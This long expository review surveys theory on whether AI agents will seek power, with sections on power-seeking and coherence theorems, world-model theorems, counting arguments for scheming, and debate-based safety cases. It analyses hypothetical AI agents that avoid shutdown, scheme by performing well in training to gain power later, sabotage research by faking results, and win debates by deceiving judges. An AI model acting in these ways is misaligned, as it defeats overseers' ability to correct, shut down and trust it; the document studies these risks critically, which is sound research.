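In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain intermediate aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, because these help with a wide range of final goals. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalized part of this thesis using Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and each state has a reward.

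Suppose an agent can take one of two actions. The first leads to state A, where it stays forever. The second lets it choose B, C or D and stay there forever. If the four states' rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward goes to the state with the highest reward, so the second action is optimal with probability 3/4.

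The theorem doesn't need random rewards. There are 24 ways to assign any four different numbers, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0, to the states. Six put the largest number on A, and 18 put it on B, C or D. When Turner and colleagues write that "most" reward functions favour an action, they mean most rearrangements of any given reward function.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as the average, over many reward functions, of the best reward the agent can get from a given state onward. For example, an agent might choose between an action that leads to one outcome and an action that lets it pick from three. If each outcome's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the first action leaves the agent with a power of 1/2. The second leaves it with 3/4, the expected value of the largest of three draws.

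If shutdown is one possible outcome, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid it. In Pac-Man, a ghost can end the game immediately, while staying alive keeps thousands of long-run outcomes available. If an agent can end up in any of 1,000 states, a given state is optimal for only one in a thousand rearrangements of the rewards among those states.

The result depends on the agent's patience. If it cares only about the reward in the next state, each action leads to one such state, so the two actions are equally likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues also point out that this part of the theory covers where optimal agents end up, not how they get there, and that in some environments gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They assume a finite environment that the agent observes completely, and note that even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal. Designers also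 don't pick a rearrangement at random. Someone who wants a machine to switch off on command will try to put the 10 on A, though Turner and colleagues warn that this may be hard.

In the small example, the tendency weakens gradually as the agent departs from exact optimality, unlike the length of the staircase, which never approaches that of the diagonal. Suppose rewards are uniformly distributed and the agent only has to get within 0.1 of the best reward. It must then take the second action in 65 percent of cases and the first in 16 percent, and either will do in the remaining 19 percent. But this assumes that the agent is nearly optimal in the situation where it makes the choice, and low training error guarantees that only for situations like those in training.

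### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the assumption of optimality. Its version of Pac-Man has three outcomes: death by ghost, a cherry and an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. An agent that picks the best outcome dies under two of the six assignments, and so does an agent that picks the worst. An agent that picks at random dies a third of the time.

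All three favour survival because they are retargetable. An agent is retargetable if, whenever its settings lead it to outcome set X, they can be rearranged to lead it to Y instead. If every setting that leads to X has n distinct rearrangements that lead to Y, then at least n times as many settings lead to Y as to X. A program that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

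Whether developers can retarget a learning agent by changing its rewards depends on how well the training method works. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game where the player must explore many rooms to collect items. DQN, an early deep learning method, never got out of the first room, so no change to the rewards for items could make it leave. Suppose a better method can explore three more rooms, one of which contains a sword. If the key in the first room is worth more than the sword, the agent stays and takes the key. If the two rewards are swapped, it leaves. Go-Explore, a method that later solved the game, can probably be retargeted to even more outcomes.

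"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" (2022) speculates that training methods become more retargetable as they improve, because a useful method can teach many different tasks. The paper judges that training an agent for a task was safe at the time, since agents couldn't learn anything as complicated as staying active against their designers' wishes.

This is a better argument than one from optimal policies, because it relies on a property developers want and can test. But it still counts reward settings, and it applies only if the agent can be retargeted between final outcomes. An agent that can be retargeted only between immediate actions has no reason to keep its options open. Turner and Tadepalli also conjecture that if a procedure approaches another that has a power-seeking tendency as its running time grows, it will show the tendency from some finite time onward.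 They don't estimate that time, which could be a minute, or could be longer than anyone will ever run the procedure.

### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, ask what happens when training has constrained the agent's goal. They consider every reward function for which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. In the game CoinRun, for instance, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so rewards for getting the coin and for reaching the end both fit what the agent had experienced. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

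The agent then faces a new situation in which it can shut down or carry on. Rearranging the rewards in states it never visited doesn't change how well a goal fits the training data. If the agent can reach n states that it can keep returning to, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, this is again 3/4.

The states have to be worth reaching despite discounting, which makes later rewards count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a state that takes 30 steps to reach and then lasts forever counts for less than one immediate visit, so it doesn't contribute to n. With a factor of 0.99, the same state counts for about 75 immediate visits.

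Krakovna and Kramar's argument relies heavily on two of their simplifying assumptions: the agent collects the shutdown reward once but can collect others repeatedly, and no reward is negative. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and there are three states that the agent can enter at once and stay in. If all rewards are uniform between 0 and 1, shutdown is optimal for only about one reward function in four million, so 3/4 greatly understates how often the agent avoids shutdown. If they are uniform between −1 and 0 instead, every further step lowers the total, and shutdown is optimal about 98.5 percent of the time. Applying the theorem therefore requires knowing whether the agent's learned goal assigns positive or negative reward to ordinary existence.

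The result also assumes that the agent learns a goal, that the new situation leads to no state seen in training, and that the learned goal is a random draw from those compatible with training. Because of the last assumption, the result is a counting argument about which goal training finds.

### How much random goals predict

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* approaches the same question through decision theory. Even if an agent's desires are random, acting rationally on them produces biases, including one toward choices that leave less to chance. In the example with four states, suppose the first action leads at random to one of five final states, perhaps because other people decide what happens after the shutdown. The agent then values that action at the average of five rewards. An average is rarely extreme, so with uniform rewards the first action is optimal only 15 percent of the time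 instead of 25. More possible outcomes after shutdown don't make shutdown more attractive unless the agent can choose among them.

Gallow also finds biases toward preserving one's own desires and toward keeping more choices available later. He finds no bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concludes that the biases only weakly support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe. A real bias can still be small. For example, if shutdown leads to one outcome and staying on leads to two, the theorem holds even if a third of goals favour shutdown.

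In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney accepts that the thesis contains some truth but doubts that it predicts much. Results that make substantial assumptions about an agent's goals or environment give limited support for a claim about nearly all goals and situations. No general notion of power can rank many of the options agents face, such as a law degree and a large plot of farmland, which each open possibilities that the other doesn't. Even in the four-state example, the agent gives up A when it keeps B, C and D, and the answer of 3/4 comes from treating the states symmetrically. Tarsney thinks the thesis predicts more when an agent could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, since that option includes almost everything the alternatives offer.

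In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad separates two claims that Bostrom's thesis combines: that certain means would increase the chance of achieving many goals, and that many agents will pursue those means. The counting results are mainly evidence for the first claim. Establishing the second requires knowing how the agent chooses, which for a network means knowing what training produced.

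### Coherence theorems

Power-seeking theorems assume an agent that already maximizes something, and coherence theorems are supposed to show why it would. The usual example is someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. If they pay a cent for each swap they prefer, after three swaps they have their original fruit back and are three cents poorer. Supposedly, any agent that can't be described as maximizing expected utility (the probability-weighted average value of outcomes) is open to some loss of this kind. *Understanding Selection Theorems* treats these results as the archetypal selection theorems.

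Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows that agents must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The theorems people cite derive expected-utility maximization from a list of axioms, and that claim isn't among their conclusions. One axiom is completeness, which requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them.

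Suppose someone can't rank a job in law against a job in music, and still can't when the law salary rises by 1,000 dollars. They aren't indifferent between the jobs, because then the raise would make them prefer law. No utility function fits these preferences, because it would have to value the music job the same as the law job at both salaries. Such a person might trade the better-paid law job for music and then music for the worse-paid law job, losing 1,000 dollars. But they can avoid this sure loss, still without a utility function, by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down.

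A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* replied that the title is plainly wrong, because the cited theorems exist. The commenter thought a critic would need a stronger case against completeness and against other ways of deriving sure losses. Some defenders use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result that connects avoiding some form of self-defeating behaviour with some form of consistency. Thornley's example refutes the strong claim, but in that one sequence of trades, the person behaves just like someone who prefers music to both law jobs. An observer would need to see other sequences to notice the difference.

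Rohin Shah had raised the opposite objection, that it is too easy to describe something as a utility maximizer. A robot that only twitches maximizes a utility function that ranks histories in which it twitches highest. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, answered that coherence arguments are still a reason to expect pressure toward pursuing outcomes consistently.

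The pressure toward consistency in training depends on how often inconsistency lowers the reward. If a losing cycle of trades comes up in one training episode in a million and loses 1 percent of that episode's reward, removing it raises the average reward by one part in a hundred million. With small random batches, a gain that small would have very little effect on gradient descent.

### From the good regulator to world models

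Another group of theorems concerns what an agent must know. In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby stated in their good regulator theorem that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. As Richens, Abel and colleagues explain in *General agents contain world models* (2025), the theorem shows only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must have a deterministic policy. Conant and Ashby interpret that policy, which assigns an action to each state, as a model of the system. This result is much weaker than the claim people have taken it to prove, that a capable agent contains a model of its world.

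The policy can be constant. For example, a regulator that has to keep the light level in a room steady can keep a blackout shutter permanently closed. The room is then always dark, so the outcome is perfectly predictable. This regulator satisfies the theorem, but its behaviour contains no information about the weather outside. The criterion also doesn't depend on whether a dark room is wanted.

More recent theorems assume that the agent is competent at many tasks but allow it to be imperfect. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it solves a decision task robustly across a large enough set of changes to that environment. For example, if umbrellas and wet streets always appear together, an agent can predict one from the other without knowing what causes either. But if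 someone hands out umbrellas on a dry day, the agent needs to know that umbrellas don't make streets wet to predict correctly that the streets are dry.

The 2025 theorem concerns new goals in a fixed environment. An agent receives a goal that consists of up to n subgoals in order, where n is called the depth. Its failure rate δ measures how far it falls short of the best possible agent. For example, if δ is 10 percent and the best agent would achieve a goal with probability 0.8, this one must achieve it with probability at least 0.72. (Reinforcement learning researchers call such a shortfall regret.) From the agent's choices alone, one can then estimate the probability P that an action in one state leads to another state, with an error of at most

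√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. In simplified form, the first is for an action to produce a certain result at most k times in n attempts, and the second is for it to do so more than k times. If the action works 30 percent of the time and n is 100, a competent agent switches from the second goal to the first when k is around 30. Repeating the choice for different values of k gives an estimate of the probability. The estimate is approximate because a wrong choice barely lowers the chance of success when the goals are nearly equally likely. Choosing a goal with a 48 percent chance over one with 52 percent is a relative shortfall of about 8 percent, which a failure rate of 10 percent permits.

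### The error bound at depths 10 and 100

| True probability | Failure rate δ | Maximum error, depth 10 | Maximum error, depth 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 25 points | 7.5 points |
| 50% | 90% | 75 points | 22 points |
| 1% | 10% | 4.9 points | 1.5 points |

At depth 10 and a failure rate of 90 percent, the bound is vacuous for an event with a 50 percent probability because it exceeds 50 points, the largest possible error. At either depth, an agent can treat an event with a 1 percent probability as impossible and still satisfy the theorem. To guarantee an estimate of that probability to within a tenth of a point, an agent with a failure rate of 10 percent would have to handle goals with about 22,000 subgoals. Richens and colleagues conclude more generally that imperfect agents need not learn about unlikely transitions.

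They also point out that for any fixed failure rate below 100 percent, the error goes to zero as the depth grows. This is correct, but real agents tend to fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose an agent completes each subgoal with 99 percent of the best possible reliability and can't recover from a mistake. Its failure rate is 63 percent at depth 100 and practically 100 percent at depth 1,000. The guarantee for an event with a probability of 50 percent is then tightest near depth 100, at about 12 percentage points, and testing the agent on longer goals doesn't improve it. With a reliability of 99.9 percent, the best guarantee is about 4 percentage points.

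The bound on the failure rate must also hold for every goal the method uses, not just on average. Richens and colleagues tested this with agents in a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth and every amount of training, the agents failed completely on some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 100 percent and the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. A simplified version of the method still recovered a fairly accurate model, whose average error fell roughly as 1/√n. This is encouraging, but it is an experimental result about one small environment. Current language-model agents do some long tasks well and fail others outright, so they probably violate the condition too.

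Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every such goal even though its policy contains no information about the transition probabilities. They also caution that a world model in their sense is information one could extract from the policy, which the agent need not use for planning.

The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed rules, where the agent can reach any state from any other. An environment with a permanent shutdown state violates that last assumption, so this theorem and the shutdown results of Turner and colleagues never both apply to the same environment as a whole. Papers that cite the theorem tend to omit such conditions. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains language models to simulate environments for agents, cites it as proof that world models are necessary for general-purpose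 agents and doesn't mention the regret condition. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem beyond fully observed environments, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) presents further selection theorems for decisions under uncertainty.

### Whether to start with unlimited agents

Researchers also disagree about whether idealized agents are the right place to start. Eliezer Yudkowsky defends starting there in the Alignment Forum's *Unbounded analysis*, using the example of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. Nobody at the time could have written a chess program even for an infinitely fast computer, because nobody had yet thought of searching through a tree of possible moves. Yudkowsky argues that if you can't solve a problem with unlimited computing power, you can't solve it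 with a limited amount, and you are "in some sense confused about the nature of the cognitive work needed". According to him, nobody can write a beneficial AI program for an infinitely fast computer either.

The same reference work concedes that suspicion of unbounded analyses is reasonable. It recommends stating exactly what is wrong with an idealized solution, then requiring the next solution to avoid that flaw. For example, an agent that checks its successor by simulating it exactly must be larger than the successor, so it can't use this method to check a successor more capable than itself. The next solution therefore has to work without exact simulation.

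The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave a related reason in its technical agenda. Researchers had no working designs for smarter-than-human systems, but they could at least study problems that almost any such system would face.

This argument is a good defence of studying the unlimited case to clarify problems. An unlimited computer can run any program that a bounded one can, so failure in the unlimited case implies failure in the bounded one. But predicting how trained networks behave requires inferring what a limited agent does from what an unlimited one does, and the chess example doesn't support that inference. We can't predict from perfect play by exhaustive search which mistakes a program makes when it can look only eight moves ahead.

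In 2018, Richard Ngo criticized the assumptions behind this research, which he called "realism about rationality". *Something like realism about rationality* describes this as the view that reasoning and intelligence are more like momentum than like fitness. Momentum has a short definition that applies to every object, while an organism's fitness depends on its surroundings and on how a biologist chooses to measure it. If intelligence resembles fitness, theories of perfectly rational agents may reveal little about the systems people build. Some researchers deny that their work depends on this view, and the participants don't agree on what the disagreement is about. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo observed that AI systems had solved several grand challenges, such as chess, with far less generality than people had expected them to need. He now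 holds a view close to the realism he criticized.

Turner has since called his own theorems' focus on optimal policies misleading for thinking about alignment. He prefers the paper on retargetability because it has some chance of applying to real training. The 2022 paper already cites his argument that reward is a signal that changes a network during training, and that the resulting network need not try to obtain reward in new situations.

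### Whether the record of deep learning theory transfers

The gaps in these arguments resemble the failures of deep learning theory. Like the universal approximation theorem, a theorem about optimal policies doesn't show what gradient descent will find. Many policies can be optimal in training but behave differently from one another elsewhere. Most of the theorems also don't specify how close to optimal an agent must be for the conclusion to hold.

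The comparison with the neural tangent kernel may be too harsh on theorems about optimal agents. Training pushes networks toward lower loss or higher reward, and developers spend enormous sums to push them further. An argument from selection may need only that networks move toward the optimum, not that they reach it. By contrast, nobody was trying to make networks behave like the neural tangent kernel, and engineers who tuned their learning rates were in effect moving away from it. Some of the newer theorems also have explicit error bounds for finite tasks, which readers can check in a given case.

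Classical theory also often erred by guaranteeing too little, as the vacuous generalization bounds did. In these cases trained networks did much better than theorists could prove, so the record does not show that networks never come close to their idealizations. Behaviour that researchers have observed in AI systems in 2026 is evidence for some of the theorems' conclusions, whether or not any of the theorems apply.

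Still, lower loss moves a network toward the optimum of its own training objective. When a language model learns to predict text, the optimum is to give each possible next token its true probability, and that objective does not reward reaching one state of the world over another. Reinforcement learning on long tasks is much closer to the theorems' setting.

How strongly training favours a property depends on how much reward the property brings during training. A model of the environment helps with almost every long task, so training favours it constantly. Avoiding shutdown changes the reward only in episodes where the agent can affect whether it is shut down. Without such episodes, training exerts no direct pressure for or against avoiding shutdown, and the agent's behaviour depends on how its learning from other tasks carries over.

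## Counting arguments about which networks training finds

Training data rarely determine how a network will behave in new situations, because many different networks fit the same data equally well. Counting arguments are attempts to predict which kind of network training will find by comparing how many networks of each kind there are. The best-known one concerns scheming, in which a model performs well in training to gain power later.

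### From many goals to a probable schemer

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) lays out the argument in four steps. One of its examples is a model rewarded for collecting gold coins during an episode, the period over which training rewards its behaviour.

1. A model that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. It could value gold coins within the episode, something that almost always goes together with them, or the reward itself.
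2. A schemer can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, such as maximizing paperclips, staples or happiness over all time. Whatever the goal is, the schemer collects coins for now because good performance helps it gain power later.
3. There are therefore more schemers than non-schemers that earn a high reward.
4. Other things equal, we should expect gradient descent to produce a schemer.

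Step 2 holds only if the model understands that it is in training and if performing well is a good way to gain power. It might not be if, for instance, training keeps changing the model's goal anyway.

Earlier versions of the argument count slightly different things. *Does SGD produce deceptive alignment?* (Xu, 2020) argues that because a powerful model pursues many things as means and few as ends, most models that pursue any given objective should be pursuing it as a means to something else. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) compares models to people who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants, Martin Luther because he is devoted to the text, and Blaise Pascal because he expects to be punished if he doesn't. There is only one possible Christ, but there can be several Luthers, because there are several equivalent ways to refer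 to the Bible, and a huge number of Pascals, because a Pascal can care about anything.

Carlsmith himself doesn't accept step 4 as it stands. Factories build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars, because they don't arrange the parts at random. Suppose there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the set of remaining goals. A hundred extra steps could then offset that ratio, and a large training run may have more than a million.

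He gives more weight to what he calls the hazy counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless something about training works against it. He estimates about a 25 percent chance of scheming in a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation, and was trained by standard methods on long real-world tasks.

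### The same argument for overfitting

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to overfitting. A network has to compute a fairly specific function to do well on new examples, whereas a network that overfits can give any output for them. More networks therefore overfit than generalize, so by this reasoning training should produce one that overfits.

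A function of ten binary variables has 1,024 possible inputs. If the training set contains 500 of them with their labels, each of the other 524 can have either label, so 2⁵²⁴ functions (about 5 × 10¹⁵⁷) fit the training data perfectly.

| Accuracy on the 524 unseen inputs | Share of the functions that fit |
|---|---|
| Between 45% and 55% | About 98% |
| At least 60% | About 2 in a million |
| At least 75% | About 1 in 10³¹ |

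If all these functions were equally likely, learning from examples would be impossible, because even with labels for 1,023 of the inputs, both labels would be equally likely for the last one.

Belrose and Pope give the example of a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 problems. There are 100 million possible problems, and the number of functions that fit those 992 has about 430 million digits. Almost none of these functions gets even half of the other problems right, but the trained network generalized.

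Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. They can memorize random labels, and Belrose and Pope also cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded mistakes on held-out examples. The resulting networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53 percent on a test where guessing scores 50. Their weights were close to those of a normally trained network that scored 98.5 percent.

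Belrose and Pope argue that both counting arguments misuse the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when nothing is known to favour any of them. The result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on it) is to be longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The probability is 1/3 if one picks the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if one picks a random point along a radius and draws the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if one picks the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method chooses uniformly, but from a different set of possibilities. Similarly, choosing uniformly among goals, among functions and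 among weights can give three different probabilities of scheming.

Belrose and Pope reject the hazy argument too, because there are also many ways to overfit. They conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less. The parody can't support a number that low, since a bad argument for scheming isn't evidence against scheming. They also give separate reasons to think that training works against scheming, but only briefly. For example, networks tend toward functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour drastically when subtle cues suggest that it can get away with scheming. But a large language model already responds very differently to prompts that differ by one word.

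An overfitted network fails on held-out examples, but a schemer does well on them for the same reason it does well in training. The good test scores of trained networks are therefore evidence against overfitting but provide little evidence about whether the networks are schemers.

### Counting programs instead of functions

Several commenters on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* replied that the parody should count settings of the weights instead of functions. Training adjusts weights, and many settings can compute the same function. Simple functions should have more such settings, because they leave more of the network free to vary.

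Suppose the weights in the ten-input example are a program of 2,000 random bits. A program that works as a lookup table needs one bit for each of the 1,024 inputs. The 500 bits for the training inputs must match the labels and the other 524 can be anything, so a random table fits with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰. If some rule fits all the labels and takes only 30 bits to write down, a random program starts with that rule with probability 2⁻³⁰, whatever bits follow. Ignoring the few bits that mark a program as a table or a rule, the single rule is 2⁴⁷⁰ times as probable as all the fitting tables together, even though the tables compute 2⁵²⁴ different functions.

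Counting weighted in this way predicts that networks will generalize when a short rule fits the data and will memorize random labels, which no short rule fits. The overfitting parody therefore doesn't work against this version of the argument.

One commenter called counting and simplicity "two sides of the same coin", because a program that doesn't specify its goal will treat whatever bits come next as its goal. Another asked what counting adds when some possibilities are far more probable than others. For example, if a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost all possible values for its bias are wrong, but one can still be confident that the true value is close to 0.6.

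For scheming, the weighted count depends on numbers that nobody has measured. Hubinger assumes that all capable models share the same knowledge of the world and the same planning procedure and differ only in their goals. Suppose an honest goal takes 30 bits to specify, while a schemer's goal takes only 5 bits to make it long-term and the rest can be random. Schemers are then 2²⁵, or about 34 million, times as probable. But if scheming also needs 40 bits of extra machinery, for instance to check whether it is safe to misbehave, non-schemers are about 33,000 times as probable. Hubinger argues that scheming takes extra computation when the model runs but no extra bits to specify, because the planner that any capable model needs can work out that it should act as if it had the honest goal.

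Carlsmith thinks that the advantage of a simpler goal is tiny. If a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, an efficient code can identify any one of them with 50 bits. At one bit per weight, that is 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights. By contrast, a schemer that uses ten of the 10,000 steps in its computation to decide to play along loses 0.1 percent of its computing time. He concludes that the extra computation probably outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

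That comparison is reasonable if simplicity matters only because it frees weights for other uses. But if training finds functions in proportion to how many weight settings compute them, a 50-bit difference changes the odds by a factor of 10¹⁵. Carlsmith distinguishes these two roles for simplicity but doesn't settle which one applies. Experiments can at least test the second role.

### Random networks and trained ones

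In 2018 Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues gave small networks random weights and recorded which function each one computed on seven binary inputs. Some functions came up repeatedly, and these were simple in the sense that their lists of outputs compressed well. If all 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions were equally likely, ten billion random networks would almost certainly all compute different functions.

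Belrose has written that networks seem biased toward functions that are simple in some sense, but that it would be shocking if this had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Compressibility is a rough substitute for that length, so the experiment counts against Belrose's expectation, at least for tiny networks. A commenter on *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* proposes a better measure of simplicity, the size of the smallest circuit that computes the function.

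In 2020 Chris Mingard and colleagues asked whether gradient descent tends to find the same functions that random weights tend to produce. They trained networks many times from different random starts and recorded how often each function came up, defining a function by how it labelled a set of test examples. They compared this frequency with the probability that a network with random weights would compute that function, given that it fits the training data. The two were strongly correlated across many orders of magnitude. If this holds generally, gradient descent acts approximately like a Bayesian sampler, which draws random networks and keeps only those that fit the data.

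Nobody can draw random networks until one fits thousands of images, so Mingard and colleagues mostly estimated the second probability from the Gaussian-process limit of infinite width. Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues avoided this approximation in 2023 by using very small training sets. They drew random weights until a network classified every training example correctly. These networks, and others found by different searches that used no gradients, had test accuracy comparable to that of networks trained by gradient descent. The method can't handle much larger training sets, because a network that labels two-class images at random gets all 16 of 16 images right about once in 65,000 draws, and all 50 of 50 about once in 10¹⁵.

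In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein, also using little training data, compared random and trained networks of different sizes. Trained networks generalized better as they got wider, but random networks that fitted the same data didn't. The benefit of width therefore came from gradient descent, not from the number of weight settings.

The preference for simple functions also depends on how the weights are initialized. In a 2025 study of Boolean functions, Mingard and colleagues varied the initial weights to move networks from an ordered regime into a chaotic one, where small changes in the input change the output drastically. This preference weakened, and the networks generalized worse. The number of functions grows exponentially with their complexity, so networks generalized well only when the probability of each function before training (the prior) fell with complexity about as fast as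 the number of functions grew.

### How far the experiments reach

*NTK/GP Models of Neural Nets Can't Learn Features* questions whether the result of Mingard and colleagues extends to the models and tasks people care about, because networks don't learn features in the infinite-width limit that the result relies on. A comment on the post cites a comparison of finite networks with their own kernels, where accuracy differed by 0.5 percentage points on handwritten digits, 13 on CIFAR-10 and 18 on part of ImageNet. Agreement between networks and kernels on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that they agree on hard ones.

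In the comments, the post's author also distinguishes the claim that every function with many weight settings is simple from the claim that every simple function has many weight settings. The mathematical proofs behind Mingard's work establish only the first. The simplicity argument for scheming depends on the second, because it moves from the claim that schemers' goals are simple to the conclusion that schemers are probable. Parity gives a reason to doubt the second claim, since ordinary networks trained by gradient descent failed to learn the parity of 30 secret bits, even though a very short program can compute it.

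These experiments measured how networks without goals label images or strings of bits, and a prior over labels doesn't directly give a prior over motives. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a trained network has a separate component that holds its goal. They see a goal as a description of behaviour. If they are right, counting the possible contents of that component is meaningless, although a network could still behave as a schemer would.

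### Uniform counts and tested priors

The evidence on overfitting in neural networks refutes any argument that relies on the assumption that training is equally likely to find any function that fits the data. That includes the strict counting argument for scheming, unless its defenders can explain why it is reasonable to treat all goals as equally likely when the same assumption fails so badly for functions.

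The objection to counting arguments does not apply when the prior is stated and tested. A preference for simple rules, for example, fits the behaviour of the CoinRun agent, which ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Moving the coin in a few percent of training episodes was enough to fix this, although countless stranger goals still fitted the training data. But the preferred rule need not be the intended one. Hubinger describes networks that learn to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. When the colours are swapped, the networks consistently classify by colour, even if the person who made the data intended them to classify by shape. Neither case tests a prior about how likely training is to produce schemers, because these systems were far too limited to scheme.

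In the 2026 discussion of *Counting arguments in AI safety*, one commenter argued that friendly goals are a tiny fraction of almost any space of possible minds, unless someone builds specific information about friendliness into the space. The author replied that, of all DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs. Someone who knew only that fraction would predict that intelligent animals have no legs, but evolution produced many that do, because legs are useful to animals that move on land. The author accepts that counting gives some evidence about AI, but gives it less weight the less the count reflects how developers train these systems.

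## Safety guarantees that assume training has converged

Researchers can try to design training so that the behaviour with the highest reward is also safe, and prove that it is, instead of predicting which network training will find. The alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) adopted this plan in its 2025 research agenda, which aims for "asymptotic guarantees". These are proofs that a system will meet some specification if training gets enough resources, such as time, network capacity and good human data. The definition doesn't specify how much is enough.

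The team's main example is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by faking results. The company trains the system to be honest through debate.

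### Debate with unlimited debaters

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards that model.

A board game shows how debate can help a limited judge settle a hard question. Suppose the question is whether White can force a win within 40 turns, with 30 possible moves at each turn. There are about 10⁵⁹ games, too many for anyone to check. In a debate, one model plays White, the other plays Black, and the judge looks only at the final position. If both models play perfectly, White will win only if it can force a win, so the judge can get the right answer from a single game.

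Irving and colleagues proved that debate with perfect play lets a judge limited to polynomial time answer any question in PSPACE. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if they take exponential time. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes described how debate can fail when the debaters are limited too. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two 300-digit primes. Both debaters can run a fast test that shows the claim is false, but no one knows a fast way to find the factors. The dishonest debater splits the possible factors into two ranges and claims that neither contains one. The opponent challenges one range, the dishonest debater splits it again, and so on for about 1,000 rounds. An opponent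 who guesses has about a 1 in 10³⁰⁰ chance of reaching the factor. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it also arose in experiments with human debaters.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2024) gave a protocol in which the honest debater needs only polynomial time, but the debaters have to write out the complete argument. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, kept the shortcut of following a single branch and changed the debaters' roles:

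1. A prover splits its claim into several subclaims.
2. An estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. The debate continues with that subclaim.
4. In the last round, human judgment settles the matter. The prover gains in proportion to the estimator's error if it named the right direction, and loses if it named the wrong one.

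If the prover splits the possible factors into ten ranges, the estimator can give each claim of "no factor here" a probability of 90 percent without having to find the false one. If the prover can't locate the factor either, it can pick any range and say that 90 percent is too low. It then gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on average it gains nothing.

But the same doubts can defeat an honest prover if the conclusion depends on every subclaim. The protocol therefore needs stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion's error probability is at most ρε whenever each subclaim's is at most ε. Suppose the claim is that most studies support a drug. If two thirds of them do, ρ is 4. If only 50 out of 99 do, one mistake can reverse the result, and ρ is 50. An honest prover with only unstable arguments loses, so the protocol fails to confirm a true answer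 but doesn't confirm a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to machine-checked proofs.

### How close to equilibrium training must get

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither debater can improve on. In this theorem, the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator responds to it. If the prover can answer all the subquestions of a stable argument, it answers most questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium.

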